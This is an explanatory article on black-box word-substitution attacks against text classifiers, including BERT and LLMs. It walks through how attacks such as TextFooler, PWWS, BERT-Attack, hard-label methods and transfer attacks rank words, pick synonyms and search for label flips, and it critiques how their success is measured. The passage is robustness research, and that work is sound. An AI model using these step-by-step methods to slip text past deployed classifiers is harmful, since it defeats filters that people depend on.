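# Word-substitution attacks on text classifiers: how black-box methods pick words, find replacements and lose meaning

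## What a word-substitution attack does and how its success is measured

A text classifier assigns a text to one of a fixed set of classes. For example, it may label a film review as positive or negative, or a news item as world affairs, sport, business or science. A word-substitution attack replaces a few words in the text with near-synonyms until the classifier gives a wrong label. The new text should still mean the same thing to a human reader. Researchers run these attacks mostly to test how robust classifiers are.

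*Is BERT Really Robust?* (Jin, Jin and colleagues, 2019) gives a typical example from a set of movie reviews. A recurrent neural network classifier correctly labelled the sentence "The characters, cast in impossibly contrived situations, are totally estranged from reality" as negative. The paper's attack, TextFooler, replaced "contrived situations" with "engineered circumstances" and "totally" with "fully", and the same classifier then labelled the sentence positive. Most people would still read the new version as a complaint, though a strict reader could object that "engineered" loses most of the criticism of the script that "contrived" expressed.

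The classifier computes a raw score, or logit, for each class, converts the logits into probabilities that add up to one, and predicts the class with the highest probability. Some classifiers return all of these numbers and others return only the predicted label, which makes a large difference to the attacker. Either way, the attacks covered here are black-box: the attacker can submit texts (each submission is a query) and read the output, but cannot see the weights or gradients of the classifier under attack (the victim classifier).

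### What counts as an adversarial example

Jin and colleagues define a valid adversarial example by two conditions. With F for the classifier, X for the original text and X_adv for the altered one:

F(X_adv) ≠ F(X) and Sim(X_adv, X) ≥ ε

Sim is a function that gives a similarity between 0 and 1, and ε is the lowest value the attacker will accept. The formula requires the prediction to change while the similarity stays at least ε, but it leaves out the correct answer. If the classifier was wrong about X to begin with, a changed prediction may be an improvement, so the definition must also require that the classifier got the original right and that the correct label stays the same. Sim is a program, so whether a high value means that two texts say the same thing is an empirical question, and much of the dispute about these attacks is about that question.

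Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020), in *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, replaced the single threshold with a set of linguistic conditions, which they illustrate on Shakespeare's "Shall I compare thee to a summer's day?". Chiang and Lee (2022), in *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?*, adapt them to word substitution. A valid adversarial example has to fool a classifier that was right about the original, and it also has to meet these conditions:

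- It keeps the meaning. ("A winter's day" breaks this one.)
- It adds no new grammatical errors. ("Shall I compares thee" does.)
- Most of its words are the words of the original.
- Nothing in it makes a reader suspect tampering. "Am I gonna compare thee" is grammatical and means the same, but nobody would take it for Shakespeare.

Not every use needs all of these. Morris and colleagues mention people who download an illegally shared PDF, who know that someone has altered the document and don't care as long as it keeps its meaning. But someone trying to get a plagiarised paper past a checker needs correct grammar.

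Preserving meaning and preserving the label are separate requirements, though papers often conflate them. Morris and colleagues imagine a classifier that sorts passages into Modern and Early Modern English. Changing "why" to "wherefore" keeps the meaning but changes the correct label. The opposite case, where the meaning changes but the label doesn't, is much more common in practice. Garg and Ramakrishnan (2020), in *BAE*, show a restaurant review in which "Our server was great" became "Our server was decent". The review as a whole is still positive, so its label is still correct, but the writer now thinks less of the server.

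These conditions have no counterpart in image research, where the idea of adversarial examples developed. An attacker can change thousands of pixels in an image by amounts too small for the eye to see. Alzantot, Sharma and colleagues (2018) write in *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples* that with text "all changes are perceptible", and replacing a single word can reverse what a document says. Words are also discrete. An attacker can shift the vector that represents a word in a harmful direction, but the new vector usually won't correspond to any word. Ren, Deng and colleagues (2019), in *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples through Probability Weighted Word Saliency*, still use the image-style definition of an original plus a perturbation whose size stays below ε. For words, the only natural reading of that size is the number of words changed, and limiting that number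 doesn't preserve meaning, because the one word changed can be "not".

Word-substitution attacks change larger units of text than misspelling attacks, which alter characters, and smaller units than paraphrase attacks, which rewrite whole sentences. Misspelling attacks rely on readers to correct the errors mentally, but a spell-checker in front of the classifier can undo many of them. Paraphrase attacks give up any limit on how much of the text changes. *RTD-Guard* (2026), a paper on detecting adversarial texts, tests only against word-level attacks because it describes sentence rewriting as low in success and poor in similarity, and word substitution as the best balance of stealth, success and meaning. Its claim about meaning is open to doubt, since it assumes that the replacement words keep the meaning.

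### The procedure in four parts

Nearly all of these attacks rank the words in a text, propose replacements, filter the replacements, and search for a combination that changes the label. TextFooler is the easiest to follow.

1. **Rank the words.** The attack deletes each word in turn, submits the shortened text and records how far the score for the correct class falls. A large fall means high word importance. It then sets aside stop words such as "the" and "when".
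2. **Propose candidates.** Starting with the most important word, it looks up as many as 50 neighbours in a counter-fitted embedding, a set of word vectors that its makers adjusted so that synonyms lie close together and antonyms far apart. These neighbours form the candidate set.
3. **Filter.** It drops candidates with a different part of speech. It puts each remaining one into the text and compares the result with the original by means of a sentence encoder, a model that turns a text into a single vector. Candidates that bring the similarity below the threshold go too.
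4. **Search.** If any surviving candidate changes the label, the attack keeps the one with the highest similarity and stops. If none does, it keeps the candidate that lowers the correct class's score the most, and moves on to the next word in the ranking. When the words run out, the attack has failed.

The attack accounts for meaning only in the candidate sets, the filters and, in step 4, the choice among several successful candidates. Its other choices depend on the classifier's score.

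Other attacks order the parts differently. Ren and colleagues' attack picks the best replacement for every word before it decides which word to change first. Alzantot and colleagues' attack has no importance ranking and draws words at random, favouring those with many close neighbours. In *TextAttack*, Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020) divide the same procedure slightly differently, into a goal function (has the label changed?), a transformation (the candidates), constraints (the filters) and a search method, which includes the ranking. Roth, Gao and colleagues (2021) used that division to survey the field in *Token-Modification Adversarial Attacks for Natural Language Processing*, because many supposedly distinct attacks differ in just one component. The division is also useful for judging published results, since a new attack with a higher success rate may have a better search or just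 a looser filter.

### Where the methods came from

The first attacks on text borrowed from image research and needed the classifier's gradients. By Ren and colleagues' account, one method from 2016 perturbed a word's vector and took the closest real word, and another, from 2017, drew on a pool of synonyms, typos and words typical of a genre. A third inserted and removed phrases, but needed a lot of human work, such as looking up related facts to insert. Alzantot and colleagues criticise the attempts to minimise the number of changed words for producing incoherent text.

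Their own genetic attack (2018) was black-box. It keeps a population of altered texts and combines the more successful ones over up to 20 generations. On 1,000 correctly classified reviews from IMDB, a movie-review collection, it changed the label in 97% of cases and altered 14.7% of the words on average. In 2019, Ren and colleagues introduced probability weighted word saliency (PWWS), which takes its synonyms from WordNet, a lexical database of English. It cut one IMDB classifier's accuracy from 84.86% to 2.00%. It was much less effective on news topics, where one classifier's accuracy fell from 90.56% to 56.72%.

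TextFooler circulated the same year and appeared in print in 2020. Its main novelty was that it attacked BERT, a pretrained transformer language model that had just become the standard basis for text classifiers and that hardly anyone had attacked in classification. Two methods from 2020, *BERT-ATTACK* (Li, Ma and colleagues) and *BAE* (Garg and Ramakrishnan), also used BERT to generate the replacement words. Both papers argue that a synonym list doesn't take into account the sentence around the word. Garg and Ramakrishnan give the example "The restaurant service was poor", where a list might offer "broke" for "poor".

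These methods became standard tests mostly because of shared software. Previously, each attack had its own code, if any was available, and papers left out small details. TextAttack put 16 attacks behind a common interface in 2020. OpenAttack followed in 2021 with 15, according to *A Survey of Adversarial Defences and Robustness in NLP* (2022). *Human-in-the-Loop Generation of Adversarial Texts* (2024) finds the two similar in function, with OpenAttack more flexible and TextAttack more rigorously designed. Researchers still use the old attacks. *destroR* (2025) calls TextFooler and BAE standard baselines, and *RTD-Guard* runs TextFooler, PWWS, BAE and a stricter version of TextFooler, all from TextAttack.

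Different implementations of the same attack can have different success rates. Morris and colleagues compared their toolkit's versions with the published figures. For TextFooler against BERT on short movie reviews, their success rate was 88.7%, close to the published 86.7%. For the genetic attack on IMDB, it was 73.0%, down from the published 97.0%. They had expected a drop because their version applies a stricter language-model filter.

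### The measures, and a worked case

Papers report four measures. After-attack accuracy is the share of all test texts that the classifier still labels correctly after all successful alterations are made. Attack success rate is the share of texts the classifier originally labeled correctly for which the attack finds a version that changes the label and passes the attack's own filters. Perturbation rate is the share of words changed, and query count is the number of texts the attacker submits to the classifier per example.

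Take BERT on MR, a collection of one-sentence movie reviews. Jin and colleagues report 86.0% accuracy before TextFooler and 11.5% after it. Out of every 1,000 reviews, then, BERT got 860 right at first and 115 after the attack, so TextFooler changed the label on 745. The success rate is

(86.0 − 11.5) / 86.0 = 86.6%

The 140 reviews that BERT had wrong from the start do not count, since there was nothing to attack.

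TextFooler's 86.6% success rate against BERT on MR counts label changes that passed a part-of-speech check and a similarity threshold. No person has to have judged the two versions equivalent, so the figure doesn't show that BERT misjudges 87% of reviews when someone rewords them. The rate also depends heavily on the filters. Morris and colleagues kept TextFooler's search but added a grammar checker and raised the similarity thresholds to levels they had set with the help of human raters, and the success rate on MR fell to 10.6%. In one of the examples that passed, changing "Skip the film" to "Skip the films" turns the prediction from negative to positive.

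The denominator needs checking too. *Differential Robustness in Transformer Language Models* (2025) divides the number of changed labels by the size of the whole test set, which gives 74.5% for the MR result. *PivotAttack* (2026) reports only the proportion of "successfully misclassified examples", which could refer to either denominator. If a paper gives accuracy before and after the attack, it is safest to calculate the success rate from those figures.

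The table below gives success rates for the five classification datasets on which Jin and colleagues attacked BERT with TextFooler, using samples of 1,000 test texts. The rates are calculated from the accuracies they reported.

| Dataset | What the classifier decides | Average words | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Success rate | Words changed | Queries per text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
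| MR | positive or negative review (one sentence) | 20 | 86.0% | 11.5% | 86.6% | 16.7% | 166 |
| IMDB | positive or negative review (full length) | 215 | 90.9% | 13.6% | 85.0% | 6.1% | 1,134 |
| Yelp | positive or negative review | 152 | 97.0% | 6.6% | 93.2% | 13.9% | 827 |
| AG's News | one of four news topics | 43 | 94.2% | 12.5% | 86.7% | 22.0% | 357 |
| Fake News | real or fake article | 885 | 97.8% | 19.3% | 80.3% | 11.7% | 4,403 |

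Most later papers choose from the same datasets. Common additions are Yahoo! Answers (ten topics), SST-2 (sentiment of single sentences) and TREC (types of question). Many authors also attack textual entailment classifiers, which decide whether one sentence follows from another. *PivotAttack* still reports results on MR, Yelp and SST-2.

A perturbation rate is hard to interpret without the length of the texts. On MR, a rate of 16.7% means three or four changed words. TREC questions are so short that changing half the text also means changing three or four words, as Garg and Ramakrishnan point out. Reported lengths can differ widely even for the same dataset. Jin and colleagues put the average AG's News item at 43 words, while Ren and colleagues put it at 278.6. Some attacks also cap the rate. Alzantot and colleagues count a review as a failure if more than 20% of its words would have to change,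 which also lowers their success rate.

Query counts matter because submitting thousands of variants of one text is slow, expensive and easy to notice. TextFooler's count grows roughly in proportion to text length, at between two and eight queries per word. Ranking takes one query per word, and testing candidate replacements takes most of the rest. The genetic attack needs many more queries. In the comparison by Li and colleagues, it needed 6,493 per IMDB review, compared with 1,134 for TextFooler and 454 for BERT-Attack.

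## What the attacker sees: logits, probabilities or only a label

A classifier converts its logits, z₁ to z_K, into probabilities with the softmax function:

p_k = e^(z_k) / (e^(z_1) + ... + e^(z_K))

The class with the highest logit also has the highest probability. Adding the same number to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, so they show how far apart the logits are but not how high they are. With two classes, the probability of the correct class depends only on the margin, which is its logit minus the other class's logit:

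p = 1 / (1 + e^(−margin))

An attacker who receives logits or probabilities (soft-label feedback) can measure a word's effect even when the predicted label stays the same. Most edits don't change the label, so an attacker who sees only the label (hard-label feedback) learns nothing from them. Some papers use "grey-box" for access to probabilities and keep "black-box" for label-only access, but here "black-box" covers both.

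Li and colleagues describe BERT-Attack in terms of logits, which they call "the only supervision we can get", and score a word by how far the correct class's logit falls without that word. Jin and colleagues assume that TextFooler receives confidence scores. The common toolkits work with probabilities. In TextAttack, the classification goal is meant for softmax outputs, and the usual attack lowers the correct label's score until the classifier stops predicting it. TextAttack has a separate goal for classifiers that return only a label.

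OpenAttack's version of BERT-Attack calls get_prob and applies softmax to the result before ranking the words. If that function already returns probabilities, as its name suggests, the code applies softmax twice. A probability of 0.953 in a two-class problem then becomes 0.71. With two classes the words keep the same order, but with more classes the order can change. A published result for "BERT-Attack" may therefore depend on a word ranking that Li and colleagues did not define.

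### When logits and probabilities disagree

Take an invented two-class example in which the attacker deletes one word at a time.

| Text | Logits (correct, other) | Margin | Probability of correct class | Drop in correct logit | Drop in probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 4, 1 | 3 | 0.953 | | |
| Without word A | 3, 1 | 2 | 0.881 | 1 | 0.072 |
| Without word B | 4, 2.5 | 1.5 | 0.818 | 0 | 0.135 |

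The correct class's logit ranks A first and gives B no importance, while the probability ranks B first. The probability is the better guide here because the label changes when the margin reaches zero, and deleting B removes half of the margin, compared with a third for A. Deleting B leaves the correct class's logit unchanged but raises the other class's logit.

A drop in the correct class's logit can be even more misleading than this. If deleting a third word lowered both logits by 2, the correct class's logit would fall further than it did for either of the other words, but the probability would stay at 0.953. An attacker who receives all the logits can avoid the problem by tracking the margin between them.

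Probabilities lose information when they are rounded. Suppose the classifier is very confident and a deletion cuts the margin from 8 to 6.5. The probability falls from 0.9997 to 0.9985, but a service that rounds to two decimals returns 1.00 both times. The attacker sees no effect, even though the margin fell by 1.5, as much as it did when word B was deleted. If most words in a text score zero because of rounding, their order in the ranking is arbitrary. With unrounded probabilities, the attacker can recover the margin as ln(p / (1 − p)). A robustness test that uses full-precision scores from a local model can therefore overstate how well the same attack would work against a service that rounds.

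### Attacks that see only the label

All three texts in the table get the same label, so a hard-label attacker cannot tell A from B. Many hard-label attacks therefore work backwards from a text that the classifier already gets wrong.

1. **Start.** Replace many words with listed synonyms until the label changes.
2. **Restore.** Put the original words back one at a time. Keep a restored word if the label stays wrong, and undo the step if the correct label returns.
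3. **Refine.** Try other replacements that keep the wrong label and bring the text closer to the original.

Suppose a classifier correctly labels "a dull film with a weak script and flat acting" as negative. The attack replaces six words and gets "a muted footage with a fragile scenario and level functioning", which the classifier labels positive. The attack can put back "film", "weak", "script" and "acting" without losing the positive label. Putting back either "dull" or "flat" makes the label negative again, so the result is "a muted film with a weak script and level acting". The attack then looks for a word that is closer in meaning to "flat" than "level" is and still keeps the positive label.

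The starting text in this example is close to nonsense, and the restoring step removes only the changes that made no difference to the classifier. The wrong label depends on the remaining changes, which in a review tend to affect the words that express the opinion. Restoring words lowers the perturbation rate, but it doesn't test whether "level" can mean "flat" when the subject is acting. The order also matters, because restoring a harmless word early can make it impossible to restore a more important one later. If the queries run out before the attack has restored enough words, the text stays heavily altered and will probably fail the filters.

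Attacks differ most in how they refine the text. *OASIS* (Chen, Xiao and Liang, 2026) describes HLBB as a genetic search, like the earlier attack by Alzantot and colleagues, and says SSPAttack relies mainly on undoing unnecessary replacements. LeapAttack estimates a direction in which the word vectors can move without losing the wrong label. The general idea is to make many small random changes, record which ones keep that label, and average those. *SEP-Attack* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes LeapAttack's method as a Monte Carlo estimate of where the decision boundary lies. It describes HQA-Attack as finding an intermediate "transition word", estimating a direction for the word vectors, and repeatedly improving the text. TextHoaxer is harder to place because *OASIS* describes it once as a search for directions in embedding space and once as a greedy test of word positions.

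LimeAttack instead tries to recover the missing ranking of words by importance. It uses a local explanatory model, a simple model that imitates the classifier on texts similar to the one being attacked. Typically, the attacker submits versions of the text with random sets of words removed and fits a linear model that predicts the label from the words that remain. The attacker uses that model's weights as word-importance scores. LimeAttack then runs a beam search, which carries several partly altered texts forward at once.

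In Chen and colleagues' comparison, LimeAttack changed 2.4% of the words in Yelp reviews when it fooled a convolutional network, and HQA-Attack changed 3.7%. But LimeAttack succeeded on 31.4% of the reviews and HQA-Attack on 81.4%. The percentages of words changed cover only successful attacks, so LimeAttack's may be lower partly because it succeeded only on reviews that were easy to flip.

### OASIS: running several hard-label attacks in a fixed order

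Different attacks succeed on different texts. Chen and colleagues try to exploit this with OASIS, which searches for the best sequence of three attacks from a pool of seven existing ones. Each attack in the sequence receives the original text and the remainder of a shared budget of 1,000 queries. The sequence stops at the first altered text that the classifier mislabels, that changes at most 10% of the words and that has a similarity of at least 0.9 to the original.

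A genetic algorithm for two objectives (NSGA-II) searched once for chains of attacks with a high success rate and a low perturbation rate, using 100 movie reviews from MR that a BERT classifier had labelled correctly. A selection rule (TOPSIS) then picked the best compromise, which was HQA-Attack, then VIWHard, then TextHacker. VIWHard uses a local model to find important words, and TextHacker keeps a running table of which edits changed the label. The attacks that were strongest on their own did not make the best chain, because they mostly succeeded on the same reviews.

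The search is more elaborate than the problem needs. Seven attacks allow only 7 × 6 × 5 = 210 chains of three. A population of 30 over ten generations can require more evaluations than that, unless the program stores the results for chains it has already tried. An exhaustive search would have taken about as much computation and guaranteed finding the best chain on the 100 reviews, although Chen and colleagues call it impractical.

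They then used the same chain, without searching again, on four other datasets and five victim classifiers: a convolutional network, an LSTM (a recurrent network), DistilBERT (a smaller BERT), and the language model Qwen2.5, once with only a prompt and once after fine-tuning. Each test used 1,000 texts. The table gives success rates in percent, first for OASIS and then for the best single attack.

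| Victim classifier | SST-2 | AG's News | Yahoo! Answers | Yelp |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional network | 52.3 / 36.5 | 60.3 / 59.1 | 79.8 / 76.1 | 85.2 / 81.4 |
| LSTM | 38.7 / 29.6 | 42.5 / 42.2 | 66.1 / 62.2 | 89.3 / 81.4 |
| DistilBERT | 44.8 / 43.8 | 36.8 / 32.5 | 61.2 / 55.6 | 75.1 / 73.9 |
| Qwen2.5, prompt only | 48.7 / 47.2 | 60.4 / 53.6 | 51.5 / 49.4 | 40.1 / 38.3 |
| Qwen2.5, fine-tuned | 42.0 / 37.5 | 41.2 / 40.4 | 56.5 / 55.8 | 64.2 / 61.3 |

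OASIS did better in all 20 comparisons, but the gain ranged from 0.3 to 15.8 percentage points, with a median of 3.3. In the case with the largest gain, a combination that other researchers had built by hand reached 48.2%, about four points less than the automatic search. The best single attack also varies by victim. HQA-Attack led on most of the trained classifiers, but on Yelp, against Qwen2.5 used with only a prompt, it reached just 16.1%, compared with 38.3% for LimeAttack. Someone who tests a classifier with one hard-label attack could easily pick one that works poorly on it and wrongly conclude that the classifier is robust.

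Chen and colleagues also tested a chain of the three strongest single attacks, starting with HQA-Attack. Against the fine-tuned Qwen2.5 on Yahoo! Answers, the chain succeeded on 49.5% of the texts and HQA-Attack alone on 55.8%. These figures are hard to reconcile, because a chain that gives its first attack the full budget should do at least as well as that attack alone, apart from random variation. Perhaps the single attacks faced looser checks, in which case some of the comparisons in the table are not like for like.

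The limits on similarity and on changed words don't guarantee sensible text, though they look strict. On SST-2, OASIS changed an average of 6.4% of the words when it attacked the convolutional network, or about one word in 16. In one of Chen and colleagues' examples, a review presumably began "there are now two signs". The checks rejected "harshly are now two signs" and "roughly are now two signs" but accepted "coldly are now two signs". Another accepted text contains "warmly found in its ability to spoof". Both accepted texts count as successful attacks, although neither is sensible English.

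### Transfer from substitute models

In a transfer attack, the attacker attacks a substitute model and submits the resulting text to the victim, which avoids most queries to the victim. The attacker has full access to the substitute's scores, so it matters much less whether the victim returns scores or only a label. The attack works only if the two classifiers make the same mistakes.

Jin and colleagues tested early on whether texts that TextFooler had altered to fool one classifier would also fool others. On IMDB, the other classifiers still labelled between 74.9% and 90.2% of these texts correctly. On SNLI, a textual entailment dataset, the range was 49.4% to 67.7%. Jin and colleagues called this a moderate degree of transfer, which overstates the IMDB result. Almost nothing transferred from the convolutional network to BERT, which labelled 90.2% of the altered texts correctly, compared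 with 90.9% of unaltered reviews. They also concluded that texts made against the more accurate BERT transfer better, but their figures only partly support this. Texts made against the LSTM fooled the convolutional network more often than texts made against BERT did, reducing its accuracy to 74.9% rather than 84.1%.

Later methods used several substitute models at once, assuming that a text that fools several classifiers will probably fool another. Ensemble ran TextFooler against a group of models. HAWR derived general replacement rules from the changes that most affected a group's predictions. In Liu and colleagues' tests against BERT on MR, Ensemble had a success rate of 19.1% and HAWR had one of 38.0%.

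Liu and colleagues' own method, SEP-Attack, also uses a group of models. To attack BERT, for example, it uses ALBERT and RoBERTa (two relatives of BERT), an LSTM and a convolutional network.

1. It draws several sets of weights for the four substitutes and keeps four sets that differ strongly from one another. Each set gives a different combined score, so the attack doesn't depend on one guess about which substitute most resembles the victim.
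2. For each set, it ranks the words and replaces them until the text has changed by more than it will finally allow (a distance of 0.2 from the original).
3. It puts original words back, choosing those whose return helps the correct class least, until the distance is within the limit of 0.15. It repeats the replacing and restoring ten times for each set of weights.
4. It tests each resulting text by swapping a few of the replacements for close synonyms. If the substitutes still tend to get the text wrong, the error probably doesn't depend on one exact wording, and the text has a better chance against an unknown model.
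5. It submits the ten best texts to the victim. The attack succeeds if any one of them gets a wrong label.

With ten queries per text, SEP-Attack fooled BERT on 70.2% of MR reviews, 58.8% of AG's News items, 93.0% of Yelp reviews and 99.1% of IMDB reviews. The attacks that rely on feedback from the victim had 100 queries and did worse on all four datasets. TextFooler succeeded on only 7.1% of IMDB reviews, but 100 queries aren't enough for it to rank even half the words in an average one. It succeeded on 85.0% in Jin and colleagues' test, where it used 1,134 queries on average. These results show that SEP-Attack does better when queries are scarce, but not how it compares when the other attacks can use more.

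Most of the success also seems to come from the basic design rather than the more sophisticated parts. On AG's News, the full method had a success rate of 58.8%, compared with 57.3% with randomly drawn weights and 58.4% without step 4. On Yelp, the rate was 89.7% with random weights and 92.7% without step 4. Liu and colleagues compare these Yelp figures with 99.1% for the full method, but that looks like a mistake, since 99.1% is their main result for IMDB and their main result for Yelp is 93.0%. Against 93.0%, step 4 adds 0.3 points.

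The bigger problem is that Liu and colleagues measure only whether the label changed. They limit the distance between the texts but report no similarity scores or human judgements. If the distance is the share of words changed, the limit allows 32 replacements in an average IMDB review, while TextFooler changed about 13. In their examples, "great pho" became "whopping pho", "organisation" in a news item became "organisms", and in a film review "engaging" became "implicate" and "good" performances became "adequate" ones. The last change weakens the praise, and the others use the wrong word. A 99.1% success rate that includes texts like these is mainly evidence that the classifiers share weaknesses.

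### When the set of labels varies

Every attack so far is designed for a classifier that picks one label from a fixed list. *Text Adversarial Attacks with Dynamic Outputs* (Wang, Liang and colleagues, 2025) considers two kinds of system that don't. A multi-label classifier may label one text "joy", "surprise" and "love" and another only "sadness". A large language model may answer "happy" even though the prompt listed "joy" instead. In both cases, an attack has no single correct-class score to lower.

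Their attack, TDOA, replaces the changing labels with a few fixed groups. The victim first labels 50 texts. A pretrained encoder turns each text and its labels into vectors, and a clustering algorithm sorts these into three groups, which might roughly correspond to positive, negative and neutral. The attacker trains a substitute classifier to predict the group, then runs an ordinary targeted transfer attack. The target is the group whose texts are on average least similar to the text under attack. TDOA finds the words whose deletion most raises the probability of that group and replaces them with the synonyms that raise it most. It stops when the substitute's prediction changes or when the similarity to the original falls to 0.94 or below. It checks the similarity only after each replacement, so the last replacement can leave the submitted text below that threshold.

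Multi-label output also needs a new success measure, because an attack can remove some of the labels and leave others. Wang and colleagues use the average share of the original labels that disappear. If an attack reduces "joy", "surprise" and "love" to "joy", it scores two thirds. On tweets labelled by emotion, TDOA scored between 41.6% and 52.9% against three multi-label classifiers. Against GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, which gave one label per text, it changed the label in 32.0% to 50.8% of cases on two datasets. When it could submit five versions of each text, the success rate rose to between 56.1% and 80.7%.

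Wang and colleagues count this as one or five queries per text, which leaves out the queries used at the start to have the victim label 50 texts. Someone who wants to attack only those 50 texts needs two queries for each. The success criterion for language models is also looser than usual. It requires only that the label changes, so a change from a wrong label to the right one would count, as would a change from "joy" to "happy".

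It is also unclear how much the substitute learns. It gets only six weight updates, from three passes through fifty texts in batches of 32. Replacing the encoder with one-hot vectors, which don't encode similarity in meaning, made no consistent difference to the results. But when Wang and colleagues used ordinary substitutes without the clustering, the scores fell by 23 to 26 points on average, so the clustering has some effect. Replacing the same number of words with random synonyms would show how much of the effect comes from the substitute and how much from labels that were unstable anyway, such as "negative" and "very negative" on a five-point scale.

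## Choosing which words to replace

If each of a text's W words has T possible replacements, the text has (T + 1)^W − 1 altered versions. For a 20-word review with ten candidates per word, that is about 7 × 10^20 versions, far too many to submit to the classifier. An attack that ranks the words and then chooses a replacement for one word at a time needs at most 20 queries for the ranking and 200 to test the candidates.

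The ranking should also keep the number of changes low. Jin and colleagues observe that only some keywords strongly influence a classifier's prediction, so an attack that starts with those should need only a few replacements to change the label.

### Three ways to score a word

TextFooler deletes the word. If the classifier still predicts the correct class Y, the word's importance is the fall in that class's score:

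I(w) = F_Y(X) − F_Y(X without w)

If the deletion changes the prediction to another class Z, TextFooler adds the amount that Z gained:

I(w) = [F_Y(X) − F_Y(X without w)] + [F_Z(X without w) − F_Z(X)]

Suppose a classifier gives the review "a dull and lifeless film" a 0.95 probability of being negative, which is the correct class. Removing "dull" lowers the probability to 0.70, so "dull" scores 0.25. Removing "lifeless" lowers it to 0.40 and changes the label to positive. Because the label changes, the negative class's loss of 0.55 is added to the positive class's gain of 0.55, so "lifeless" scores 1.10 and ranks first.

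With two classes, the second formula doubles the score but doesn't change the ranking, because a deletion that changes the label always lowers the correct class's probability more than one that doesn't. With more classes, it can change the ranking. Suppose the correct class has a probability of 0.50 and its closest rival 0.20. Deleting one word lowers the correct class to 0.30 but leaves it in the lead, so that word scores 0.20. Deleting another lowers the correct class only to 0.35 but raises the rival to 0.40, so that word scores 0.15 + 0.20 = 0.35. The second word ranks higher because deleting it raises a single rival enough to change the label.

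BERT-Attack puts BERT's mask token, the placeholder for a hidden word, where the word was, and measures the fall in the correct class's logit o_Y:

I(w) = o_Y(S) − o_Y(S with w masked)

The other words keep their positions, but the formula does not include changes in the other classes' logits. Li and colleagues then allow changes only to a fixed percentage of the highest-ranked words.

PWWS combines two measurements. Word saliency is the fall in the correct class's probability when a token for an unknown word replaces word i:

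S_i = P(Y | X) − P(Y | X with word i unknown)

PWWS also tries every synonym of the word and records the largest fall that any of them achieves:

ΔP_i = P(Y | X) − P(Y | X with the best synonym for word i)

It replaces words in descending order of

H_i = softmax(S)_i × ΔP_i

Here the softmax function, which classifiers use to turn logits into probabilities, turns the saliencies of all the words into weights that add up to one.

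Suppose that "dull" and "lifeless" have saliencies of 0.25 and 0.55 and the other three words have saliencies of 0. The softmax turns the first two into weights of 0.21 and 0.29. If the best synonym for "dull" lowers the probability by 0.40 and the best one for "lifeless" lowers it by 0.20, their scores are about 0.085 and 0.058. PWWS therefore starts with "dull", while TextFooler starts with "lifeless". Two saliencies in the same text can differ by at most 1, so the softmax can't weight one word more than about 2.7 times as heavily as another. In practice, the order depends mostly on how much each word's best synonym lowers the probability.

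### What the ranking adds

Jin and colleagues tested TextFooler against BERT with words chosen at random instead of by importance, keeping the share of changed words the same (16.7% on MR, 22.0% on AG's News and 18.5% on SNLI).

| Dataset | Accuracy before the attack | After, with ranking | After, with random choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| MR | 86.0% | 11.5% | 68.3% |
| AG's News | 94.2% | 12.5% | 80.8% |
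| SNLI | 89.4% | 4.0% | 59.2% |

On MR, random choice cuts the success rate from 86.6% to 20.6%. Jin and colleagues conclude that the attack is ineffective without the ranking.

The effect was much smaller for BERT-Attack. On MNLI, a textual entailment dataset, BERT's accuracy fell from 85.1% to 7.9% when the attack started with the most important words, to 20.2% with random order and to 27.2% when it started with the least important words. Even starting with the least important words therefore succeeded on about two thirds of the texts. The share of changed words rose from 8.8% to 12.2% and 15.0%, but the sentences under attack average only 11 words, so the number of changed words rose only from about one to a little over one and a half. Li and colleagues also report that similarity to the original fell from 0.68 to 0.60 without the ranking. However, their main results give 0.55 for the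 same ranked attack, and 0.68 for an attack on the other sentence of each pair, so that comparison is probably a mistake.

The two experiments may differ so much because Jin and colleagues fixed the number of changes. An attack that can keep going will eventually reach the important words, whatever order it tries words in. *Searching for a Search Method* (Yoo, Morris and colleagues, 2020) compared rankings without such a limit, using the same candidates and filters for each. Its results against BERT are below, as success rates with the average number of queries in brackets. HowNet, like WordNet, is a lexical database. The gradient ranking is not a black-box method.

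| Dataset and source of candidates | Deletion | PWWS score | Gradient | Random order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp, counter-fitted embedding | 33.7% (189) | 35.3% (259) | 33.2% (55) | 29.9% (61) |
| Yelp, HowNet | 91.9% (364) | 95.1% (1,300) | 77.6% (189) | 72.3% (279) |
| Yelp, WordNet | 54.3% (238) | 58.2% (395) | 53.7% (94) | 53.9% (118) |
| MR, counter-fitted embedding | 17.0% (29) | 21.0% (41) | 19.8% (14) | 17.6% (12) |
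| MR, HowNet | 53.6% (59) | 73.6% (205) | 56.6% (46) | 48.8% (49) |
| MR, WordNet | 54.0% (40) | 58.2% (71) | 53.4% (24) | 53.4% (24) |

In three of the six comparisons, random order comes within one percentage point of deletion and uses about half the queries or fewer. It falls far behind only on Yelp with HowNet. The PWWS paper shows a similar pattern. Ren and colleagues compared an attack that ordered words by saliency alone with one that went through the text from left to right. Saliency order lowered accuracy further in three of the six pairs of dataset and classifier, left-to-right order did so in two, and the two tied in one. Ordering words by the full PWWS score lowered accuracy more than either method in all six.

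Ranking has a clearer effect on how much of the text changes. In *A Strong Baseline for Query Efficient Attacks in a Black Box Setting*, Maheshwary, Maheshwary and Pudi (2021) attacked BERT on IMDB with WordNet synonyms. When they replaced words in random order, the attack succeeded on 90.5% of reviews and changed 13.3% of the words. With their own ranking, it succeeded on 96.4% and changed 7.5%. In an average review of 215 words, that is about 29 changes compared with 16. The TextFooler experiment is therefore good evidence that ranking matters when an attack may change only a few words, but it greatly overstates how much ranking matters to an attack with no such limit.

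### Saving queries

At one query per word, ranking the words in an average IMDB review takes 215 queries, which is less than a fifth of TextFooler's total of 1,134 but nearly half of BERT-Attack's 454. Ranking's share also grows when strict filters reject most candidate replacements, because few are left to test. In Yoo and colleagues' test on Yelp with the counter-fitted embedding, ranking used most of the queries for this reason. TextFooler could easily use fewer queries by discarding stop words before scoring instead of afterward.

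PWWS is more expensive because it tests every synonym of every word before it replaces anything. Maheshwary and colleagues try to keep the benefit of testing real synonyms without submitting them all. Their method scores each word in four steps:

1. A separate attention model, which learns to weight words by their relevance to a classification, gives every word a weight α. The attacker trains it on a different dataset (Yelp for an attack on IMDB, for example), and running it takes no queries to the victim.
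2. The attack puts each synonym of the word into the text, discards versions that fail the filters, and turns the rest into vectors with a sentence encoder.
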